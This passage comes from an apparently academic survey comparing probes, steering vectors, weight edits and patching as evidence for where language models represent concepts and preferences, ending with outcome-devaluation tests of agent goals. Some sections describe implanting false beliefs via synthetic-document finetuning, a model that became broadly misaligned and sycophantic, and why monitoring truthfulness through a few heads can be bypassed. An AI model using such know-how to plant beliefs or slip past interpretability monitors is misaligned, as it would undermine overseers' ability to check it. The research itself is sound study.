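How much steering power a probe gives up is less consistent. Sadeghi and Becker forecast it by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference matters:

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ cos(w, Δμ) × (strength allowed for w / strength allowed for Δμ).

Near the probe end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those for the mean difference. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect. In the main experiments, the probe used different texts from the ones being steered, such as a long extract from a review instead of its opening words. The last column comes from a control with matched texts.

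| Concept and model | Forecast | Measured | Measured with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The figure of 1.30 is mostly due to a weaker mean difference. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect in Gemma by two-thirds. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family at first steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Preference experiments can have the same mismatch between training and steering texts. For example, Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on messages with one task and steered on messages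 with two.

Another concept, "unknown", is closer to a preference because its labels come from the model's own behavior. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model factual questions six times and labeled a question "unknown" if none of the answers was correct. Steering along the mean difference raised the share of questions on which the models admitted ignorance by 18 to 44 percentage points where their wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. Where the wrong answers varied, a probe direction worked about as well in Qwen (a gain of 28 points, against 30 for the mean difference) and Gemma (18 for both), but not in Llama (32 against 44). The gap between predicting well and steering well may therefore be small for some dispositions, as the strong effect of Gilg and colleagues' probe-based vector in Gemma also suggests.

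Researchers could run the same comparison on preferences. If they fit a probe to utility scores by ridge regression, its weights are (C + λI)⁻¹c, where C is now the covariance of all the activations and c lists each activation's covariance with the score. The vector c replaces the mean difference and requires almost no computation.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so they translated it from model A's activations into model B's. Because a probe is a scoring rule, they in effect translated B's activations into A's and scored them there. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probes. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the effect of B's own, a lower percentage than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages measure different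 things, and some of the loss may come from the maps. Still, a preference probe that works in a second model is weak evidence that the matching steering vector will work there.

### The predict/control discrepancy

Bhalla and colleagues found a similar gap when they proposed intervention as a general test of interpretability methods. Their first metric, the intervention success rate, is how often turning up a feature, such as "coffee", puts that feature into the model's output. Their second, the coherence-intervention tradeoff, is how much the text's quality falls as the success rate rises. They tested ten simple topics, including chess, snow and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them.

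All the probes identified the topics with 100% accuracy on both training and test sentences, but steering with them required large edits to get a topic into the output. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which translate activations directly into vocabulary tokens, did better, succeeding about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

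The choice between a discriminant and a mean difference can't explain all of this, because the mean-difference steering vectors in Bhalla and colleagues' study also did poorly and pointed in similar directions to the probes. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the training sentences. They also suggest that probes may pick up what the text has already mentioned, while the lenses pick up what the model is about to write. A preference probe could have the same problem if it detects the description of a task rather than the model's reaction to it.

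*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Another language model rated each steered output from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
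|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which learns features without labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference are nearly tied at detection, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. The sparse autoencoder is far worse than the probe at detection but steers better. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor guide to which of these vectors to steer with.

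Newer methods have changed some of the rankings. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method that beats prompting on two of the benchmark's four combinations of model and layer, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines. Prompting remains a strong choice when the only goal is to change behavior, but it is less useful for testing a claim about a particular internal direction, because a prompt can change a model's choices through many internal mechanisms.

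### Inputs and models that resist steering

A steering vector that works on average can still push many answers the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

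Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well: how clearly the activations for the two answers separated along the mean difference, and how closely the difference for each question agreed with the average. For example, suppose switching from one answer to the other changes the activations by (0.2, 1) on one question and by (0.2, −1) on another. The average is (0.2, 0), which has a cosine of only about 0.2 with either change. The large second components cancel, so the steering vector contains only the small first component, which both changes share.

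Better training prompts did not help much. Braun tried seven styles of prompt, and the resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they steered about equally well and mostly succeeded on the same datasets. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors. If so, unreliable steering could be a sign that a label like "prefers harmless tasks" covers several mechanisms.

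Braun found a discriminant direction that fully separated the two answers even for a dataset that steered poorly. But Braun fitted and tested it on the same 1,000 activation vectors, each with 4,096 entries. When vectors have more entries than there are examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups, whatever the labels mean. Perfect separation is therefore evidence of a real representation only if it holds on new examples.

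Stronger steering doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strengths didn't work on about a quarter of prompts. Extreme strengths nearly always shifted the model's answer but often left the text incoherent or off-topic.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at different layers to favor true answers. It raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family DoLa's developers had used. Even with the best settings, only one of nine other models improved, while five stayed the same and three got worse. The other two methods insert vectors meant to replace worked examples in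 a prompt, and their success also varied widely. Researchers have used a different kind of steering on preferences, so the exact rates don't apply there. Given these results, though, it would not be surprising if a preference vector worked in Gemma and failed in Qwen.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change what a steering vector does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes experiments on social bias in which steering reduced stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended. In fine-tuned models it mainly reduced unrelated outputs, but overall scores did not show this difference. For example, a model might give 50 stereotyped answers, 30 that go against the stereotype and 20 irrelevant ones before steering, and 50, 45 and 5 after it. The stereotyped share of relevant answers would fall from 62.5% to 52.6%, even though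 the number of stereotyped answers stayed the same.

A KL budget on neutral text might not catch this, since a change that barely affects the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could still have a large effect on refusals or flattery. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a more specific check. It steers one behavior at a time and measures how fast every other behavior changes as the steering gets stronger. To test a claim about goals, researchers could measure preferences in the same way.

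### Choosing where to steer

The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for changing it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion in models that process several kinds of media. The layer where probes worked best varied across nearly the whole depth of the network, while steering consistently worked best in the middle-to-late layers. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector steered best several layers before the one where their probe was most accurate.

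Researchers can instead run an experiment to choose where to steer. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) did this for attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. They gave a model paired prompts, such as requests to answer the same question in prose and in verse. While the model processed the prose prompt, they replaced one head's output with its output from the verse prompt and measured how much more likely the verse answer became. They then steered the heads with the largest effects.

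They compared the heads chosen by replacement with those where a probe could best tell the two kinds of response apart, and with random heads. Across three models and three tasks (refusal, sycophancy and verse), steering succeeded 40% of the time with the heads chosen by replacement, 34% with those chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. When the steering vector was a mean difference, the averages were 51%, 37% and 32%. There were exceptions, such as one steering method on the verse task in Qwen, which succeeded 45% of the time with the heads chosen by probes and 20% with those chosen by replacement. Choosing heads by switching them off to see which mattered did no better than choosing at random.

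Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found the same pattern at OpenAI. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice, and compared two sets of 100 features. They chose the first set by estimating how much each feature contributed to the bad answers, and the second by measuring how much more active each feature was than in a well-behaved model. The first set contained more features that could steer the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

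The strongest feature in that experiment was also the strongest in another experiment, which used a model that endorsed users' beliefs too readily. The feature was associated with outrage and extreme language, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". A researcher who had seen only one of the experiments might have named it after a harmful goal or a wish to please. Choosing a feature for its causal effect makes steering more likely to succeed, but success doesn't show that the feature represents the goal in question.

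### What a failed steer says about a claimed goal

Suppose a probe accurately predicts which tasks a model will choose, but steering the model along the probe's weights doesn't change its choices. Testers can still use the probe as an alarm on similar tasks, because it still predicts accurately. The failure may be evidence against the claim that the model uses this direction when it chooses, and that evidence is stronger if the claim implied a large shift.

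Suppose steering along the mean difference would move a choice from 50% to 80%. If the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push 1.4 times as strong, the predicted effect is 0.42 times as large on the log-odds scale, which would move the choice to only 64%. In 20 trials, that is about 13 choices instead of 10, a difference that random variation could easily hide. The same caution applies to Gilg and colleagues' small test on Qwen.

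The quality of the probe also matters. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) concerns models that give in and change their answers. Removing directions from probes that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the weaker probe predicted the behavior significantly better than chance. Removing one from a probe that scored 0.778 made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. The directions came from three different models, so this doesn't establish a threshold, but failing to steer with a mediocre probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a preference.

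Steering sometimes fails at the right location because the edit is too simple. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), other tests had confirmed that a site played a causal role in the behavior. Adding a direction there had an effect that grew steadily with the direction's strength, but never became large enough to produce the behavior.

A failure to steer is more informative if the researcher has searched over layers and strengths, tried the mean difference or its equivalent for scores, and run enough trials to detect the predicted shift. It also helps to steer something else, such as sentiment, in the same model with the same procedure and budget. If sentiment moves and the preference doesn't, the tools are probably not at fault. The likelier explanation is then one that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives for accurate probes in general. Either the probe relies on a mere correlate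 of the preference, or later layers don't use the information it detects.

Even a thorough failure to steer the model would not show that it lacks the preference. The model might compute the preference from many directions, or in a form that the probe can't read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a task without examples, and found that they often worked even when the logit lens could not read the correct answer at any layer. A researcher who fails to steer a model's preference for harmless tasks should therefore withdraw the claim to have located the preference, and go back to using the model's choices to judge whether the preference exists.

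## Edits to weights and components, and what their success shows

When researchers fail to steer a preference, they have reason to doubt that they have located it. They also treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, break this second argument into four steps. Researchers use a heuristic, such as a probe, to choose a location that may be responsible for some behavior. They run the model on a set of inputs and record its activations there. They edit those activations and have the model generate new outputs. If the behavior changes as expected, they conclude that the location holds the concept.

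The same reasoning could support a claim that a model's preference for harmless tasks is located in a few attention heads. Most tests of this reasoning have instead used facts and truthfulness, which are easier to check than preferences.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A model gives the answer "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%, but adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then rerun the noisy prompt while copying in the original activations at one token and a few neighboring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations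 carry information about the fact.

Meng and colleagues then edited facts with a method they called ROME, which changes one weight matrix W in one feed-forward block:

W' = W + abᵀ.

For an input vector x, ROME's edit adds (b·x)a to the block's output. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME computes a vector b that responds strongly to the Eiffel Tower and weakly to other subjects, and a vector a that pushes the answer toward "Rome". The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

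Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing and editing also agree about individual facts, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. They measured an edit's success by a rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

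If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work better where tracing finds more of that fact. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between edit success and tracing results was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

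One possible reason is that ROME rarely failed, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

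They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may therefore be right about where a model stores a fact, even though an edit elsewhere works just as well. In that case, a successful edit is not evidence that the tracing was right.

### Truthfulness in randomly chosen heads

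Wang and Veitch found a case in which the four-step argument looks convincing but fails. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They steered those heads along the difference between their average activations for true and false answers. They scored the model's new answers for truthfulness and informativeness, since a model could avoid all falsehoods by never answering.

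As a control, they did the same with 16 random heads, and repeated this 16 times. Steering the heads chosen by probing worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the 16 heads chosen by probing hold the model's concept of truth.

The comparison was unfair, however, because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its steering vector will be mostly noise. The random heads therefore had worse vectors, but may not have been worse places to intervene.

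To compare the locations fairly, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each one. They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers, raising the probability of the true answer relative to the false one up to a set limit. In each layer, the edit adds

(a·o)Wb

to the residual stream. Here o is the combined output of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that carries this output into the residual stream, and a and b are vectors learned in training. The entries of b are zero except at the selected heads, so b determines what the edit adds there. The product a·o sets the strength of the edit for each input.

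These optimized edits worked about as well on the 16 probed heads as the same training did on every head. In many cases they also worked as well on the random heads, including sets that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of the 24 edits matched the result of training every head, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

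The edits succeeded because of the optimization, regardless of their location. Later layers respond to the total in the residual stream, and training can often find a change to that total that makes true answers more likely, wherever the edit is made. The edits were also less local than they sound, because only b was restricted to the selected heads. Even an edit at a single head could use a to read the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer.

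A successful edit is then only weak evidence that the edited head holds the concept of truth. Suppose one head did hold it, and an optimized edit there was certain to work. Since about one random head in five passes the same test, a success would multiply the odds that a given head is the right one by at most 24/5, or 4.8. With 1,024 heads, that head would still probably be the wrong one. For sets of 16 heads, the factor would be closer to 1.

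A successful edit still shows that people can change the behavior from that location, which may be all a developer needs. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one, yet give both low probabilities and write something else, so the probed heads might matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that this advantage isn't rigorous evidence of localization either. A company that wanted to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads would need to know that the behavior can't change without involving those heads, and these experiments suggest that it can.

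The study covers one model and one behavior, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behavior is located. In general, the more freely an edit can adapt to its target, the less its success shows about what was in the model before. Retraining a whole model to match a citizens' assembly, as Mazeika and colleagues did, is an extreme case. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector is less open to this objection because they fitted it to utility scores rather than training it to change choices.

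### Success through an unused pathway

An edit can also succeed by opening a route through the network that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen in activation patching, where researchers run a model on one input and copy in activations from another. They can copy only the part along a direction v of length 1, which changes the activations h to

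h + (v·h' − v·h)v,

where h' contains the activations from the other input.

Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then outputs 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The output is always x, and all of it comes from the third activation. The first activation varies with x but is multiplied by 0, so it has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

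Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two activations equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Changing the input to 5 would give the same output, but here the third activation, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch used the first activation's information about the input to change the second activation, which affects the output.

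Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to". It tracks which name came first and uses this to answer "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in a feed-forward block and another in the residual stream just after it, so that patching along either direction would make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead, measured in logits. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

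| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, minus the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the trained direction that could not influence the output on its own eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole block, which should have transferred any information about name order that the block normally passes on, made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

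These results may also explain why ROME works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along a single direction. When they removed the ignored part of each edit's direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer "Rome" in a block that never stored the Eiffel Tower's location.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that in the three-activation network, even the direction everyone considers genuine fails the test. Patching the third activation from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but the output is only 1.8 after removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. They also object that the patch in the feed-forward block made GPT-2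 switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They criticize the experiments that patched facts for training each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work on others.

The first objection is right that the test cannot settle the matter alone. The comparison with patching the whole block is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues concede that a block could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they think it implausible that this happens in block after block. The two groups also agree more than their dispute suggests. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks carry hardly any information about name order, while the residual stream carries a good deal.

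### Tests that any network can pass

Some researchers go beyond locating a concept and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as rating two tasks for harm and then choosing the less harmful one. To test this in a framework called causal abstraction, they look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then copy the activations matched to a harm rating from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the network's choice changes as it would under the algorithm.

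Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is worthless if any mapping is allowed. Under fairly mild assumptions, there is a mapping that makes any given network match any given algorithm. The main assumptions are that the activations preserve all the information in the input and that some setting of them produces each possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then compute the algorithm's output and set the activations so that the network produces it, so the network contributes almost nothing to the computation.

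They confirmed this on the task with the two names. Using nonlinear mappings, they matched an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model. In another experiment, the nonlinear mappings failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input therefore offers some protection, as does running the whole procedure on an untrained network as a control.

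Another safeguard is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, and linear mappings have a similar problem.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing. A linear mapping can join this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They also found such features in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Likewise,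 a researcher could join a direction that detects cooking to one that makes a model pick the second option, and wrongly report that the model likes cooking.

In the verb example, a prediction test would expose the mistake, because the unedited model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". A claim about a preference should therefore have to predict both the unedited model's choices and the effects of an edit.

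### Compensation after an edit

Edits can also fail even when the attribution is right. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two heads flags it as harmful. Removing one head changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute in a large model, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs.

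Other components may also compensate for one that researchers remove. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased another layer's effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found similar "self-repair" in several models when they removed single attention heads. The repair was imperfect, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect.

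Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to make the repair. In their account, some components push against an important one all the time, and removing the important component also removes what they were pushing against. They tested four models on judging whether statements are true. Instead of only deleting the signal from the one or two most important neurons, they varied its strength λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component closely followed a straight line,

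E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is negative for a component that opposes it.

For example, suppose that an important neuron adds 4 to the model's lead for the right answer, a counterweight driven by the neuron's signal subtracts 1.5, and everything else adds 3. The lead is then 5.5. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the lead falls by only 2.5, to 3. The neuron's net effect is 2.5, but this figure understates the neuron's direct contribution of 4 by more than a third.

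Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. The researchers selected components whose outputs were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion that opposed the signal may not be typical. The results also come from one task, so they don't show that all self-repair works this way.

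Redundancy or compensation might explain why Gemma's choices barely changed when Gilg and colleagues deleted their preference vector. But researchers could explain any failed edit this way. To make the explanation testable, a researcher should name the component that is supposed to compensate, disable it together with the original one, and show that this changes the behavior more than disabling the same number of other components does.

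### How deeply an edited belief takes hold

Even a reliable edit may change only what a model says in answer to one kind of question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believed 24 false statements, such as that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, they tried to implant each belief with a persuasive prompt, with AlphaEdit (a more recent relative of ROME), and with synthetic document finetuning. This last method trains a model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat the statement as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

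They judged a belief's depth in three ways. They measured generality with tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They measured robustness by telling the models that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in texts that repeated the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used linear probes to test whether the models represented the false statements internally the same way they represent true ones.

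| Method | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly good | Poor | Mostly passes |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly good | Mostly good | Mostly passes |

Models prompted with false claims used them in their work and passed the standard probe test but often abandoned them in debate, so neither using a claim nor passing the probe test was enough to show deep belief. Training on documents worked less well for blatant falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

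In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The models may still have believed the detected falsehoods, because the probes seem to have relied partly on how surprising a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

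A later method trains a model on synthetic documents while its prompt states the relevant fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that this works better than prompting alone, but that the model still gives up the beliefs when someone argues against them over several turns.

### A depth test for an edited value

Slocum and colleagues note that some safety applications may require implanting values, which they did not test. Suppose developers want an assistant to be thriftier with its users' money, and train it on documents that describe it as thrifty. The assistant might come to believe and say that it is thrifty without choosing cheaper options. A depth test for values has to distinguish this belief from actual thrift, so most of its evidence should come from choices in which nobody mentions thrift.

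The developers could test generality by predicting a specific trade-off. If the assistant used to choose as though an hour of a user's time were worth $30, and the training is meant to lower this to $10, it should stop booking a train that costs $40 more and saves two hours. It should also pick cheaper servers when it writes code, but its choice between two seats at the same price should not change. Effort needs a separate test, as it does with steering.

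Robustness is harder to judge for values than for facts. A model that gives up a false belief about ovens has corrected a mistake, but how much it values money may not be a mistake at all. A reasonable person can change their values after hearing a good argument. The developers would therefore need a baseline, such as how often the assistant abandons an original value of similar strength when given equally persuasive arguments.

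There is also no direct equivalent of a truth probe. The closest substitute is a preference probe trained before the edit, which should rate cheap options more highly afterward. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because retraining can change a model's preferences and also stop the old probe from working, as it did in the sadistic version of Qwen. Training can also leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the value.

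Finally, the developers would need a control for the training itself, such as a second copy of the assistant trained on the same documents, rewritten to describe someone else as thrifty. If both copies chose the cheaper train equally often, training on text about thrift would explain the change as well as a new value would.

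## Swapping the reward or the stated objective

An assistant that always books the cheapest train may be trying to save its user money, or it may only have learned to pick the lowest price. A tester could distinguish these explanations by making the fare irrelevant to the user's spending, for example by letting the assistant find out that the user's employer refunds every fare in full. An assistant that was trying to save the user money should then start choosing faster or more comfortable trains, while one that had only learned a routine should keep booking the cheapest. Psychologists have tested animals this way for more than 40 years.

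### Making an outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed less than the control group. This method is called outcome devaluation.

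During the final test, pressing the lever produced no food. If it had, the rats could have stopped because each press now brought something unpleasant. Without that feedback, they could stop only by combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that the food is bad. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong, so acquiring an aversion can't by itself explain the difference between the groups.

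Some rats keep pressing a lever for food after the food has been devalued, even though they would reject the food if offered it (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). Psychologists call this a habit, and they call an action goal-directed if devaluing its outcome reduces it. Before the devaluation, habitual and goal-directed rats both press the lever and get food, so a reward function inferred from their pressing could fit both equally well.

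The result of a devaluation test depends on training. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn food by pressing a lever while a tone was on. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought food but stayed goal-directed when only half did, although the number of rewarded presses was the same. Bouton also reports that a change of surroundings can weaken a habit or make the action goal-directed again. The test therefore shows what controls an action in one setting after one kind of training, and the answer may differ in other settings or after other training.

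Many researchers explain the difference in terms of two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it. A model-based learner predicts an action's outcome and uses the current value of that outcome. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the rat experiment, with food worth 1 during training and −1 after it has been paired with poison. At the start of the final test, a purely model-free learner would still value pressing at about 1 and keep pressing, while a model-based learner would value it at −1 and stop at once. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question this explanation and link habits to repetition instead.

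### Devaluation tests for language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which an agent estimates heights and can take as many measurements as it likes. The number of measurements is an unreliable sign of how determined the agent is to get the answer right, because a model sometimes gets stuck in a loop. We can't tell from the count whether the behavior is habitual or deliberate.

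A devaluation test might show whether an agent acts to get a particular outcome, if the experimenter changes the value of the outcome without mentioning the action. Telling an agent that accuracy no longer matters is close to telling it to stop measuring, so if it stops, it might just be following instructions. A better design would copy the rat experiment. Suppose an agent earns blue credits by filing reports and receives green credits for free. It then reads a notice that one color of credit has expired, with no mention of reports. If the agent files reports to get credits, it should file fewer when the blue credits have expired than when the green ones have, even before it sees any consequences.

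*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model may respond as its training text suggests a person would, without having anything like the person's underlying state. To check for this, they have models from other developers predict the result. They tried this check on a published study in which GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three other models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the study's results don't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state or was continuing a familiar kind of text.

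Schulz and Scheuber want evidence about human psychiatric conditions, which is more than most claims about an agent's goals require. If an agent reliably stops working for worthless credits, an interpretationist would say that it wanted the credits, wherever it learned this behavior. Testers can still easily reduce the problem by letting the agent try to spend the credits and fail, instead of having it read a notice. The agent would then have less text to extrapolate from.

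*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a related test that uses steering as the reward. In a maze, experimenters would steer a model in a positive direction when it finds gold and in a negative direction when it finds mold, and later reverse the two. If steering works as a reward, the model should then look for mold even after the steering stops. Unlike the rats, the model would experience the reversed steering before the final test, so a change in its behavior would show that it learns from the steering, but not that it had been pursuing gold as a goal.

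An agent that keeps working after a devaluation may still be goal-directed if the outcome hasn't really lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make people's goal-directed actions look like habits. In the example with credits, the tester could check for this by offering the agent a choice between expired credits and something of trivial value. The test also needs enough runs, because variation between them could easily hide a small effect. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports ten runs in which Claude Opus 4 chose among four themes under the same cost condition, and one theme's share of the choices ranged from 25% to 50%.

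### Training a new agent on an inferred reward

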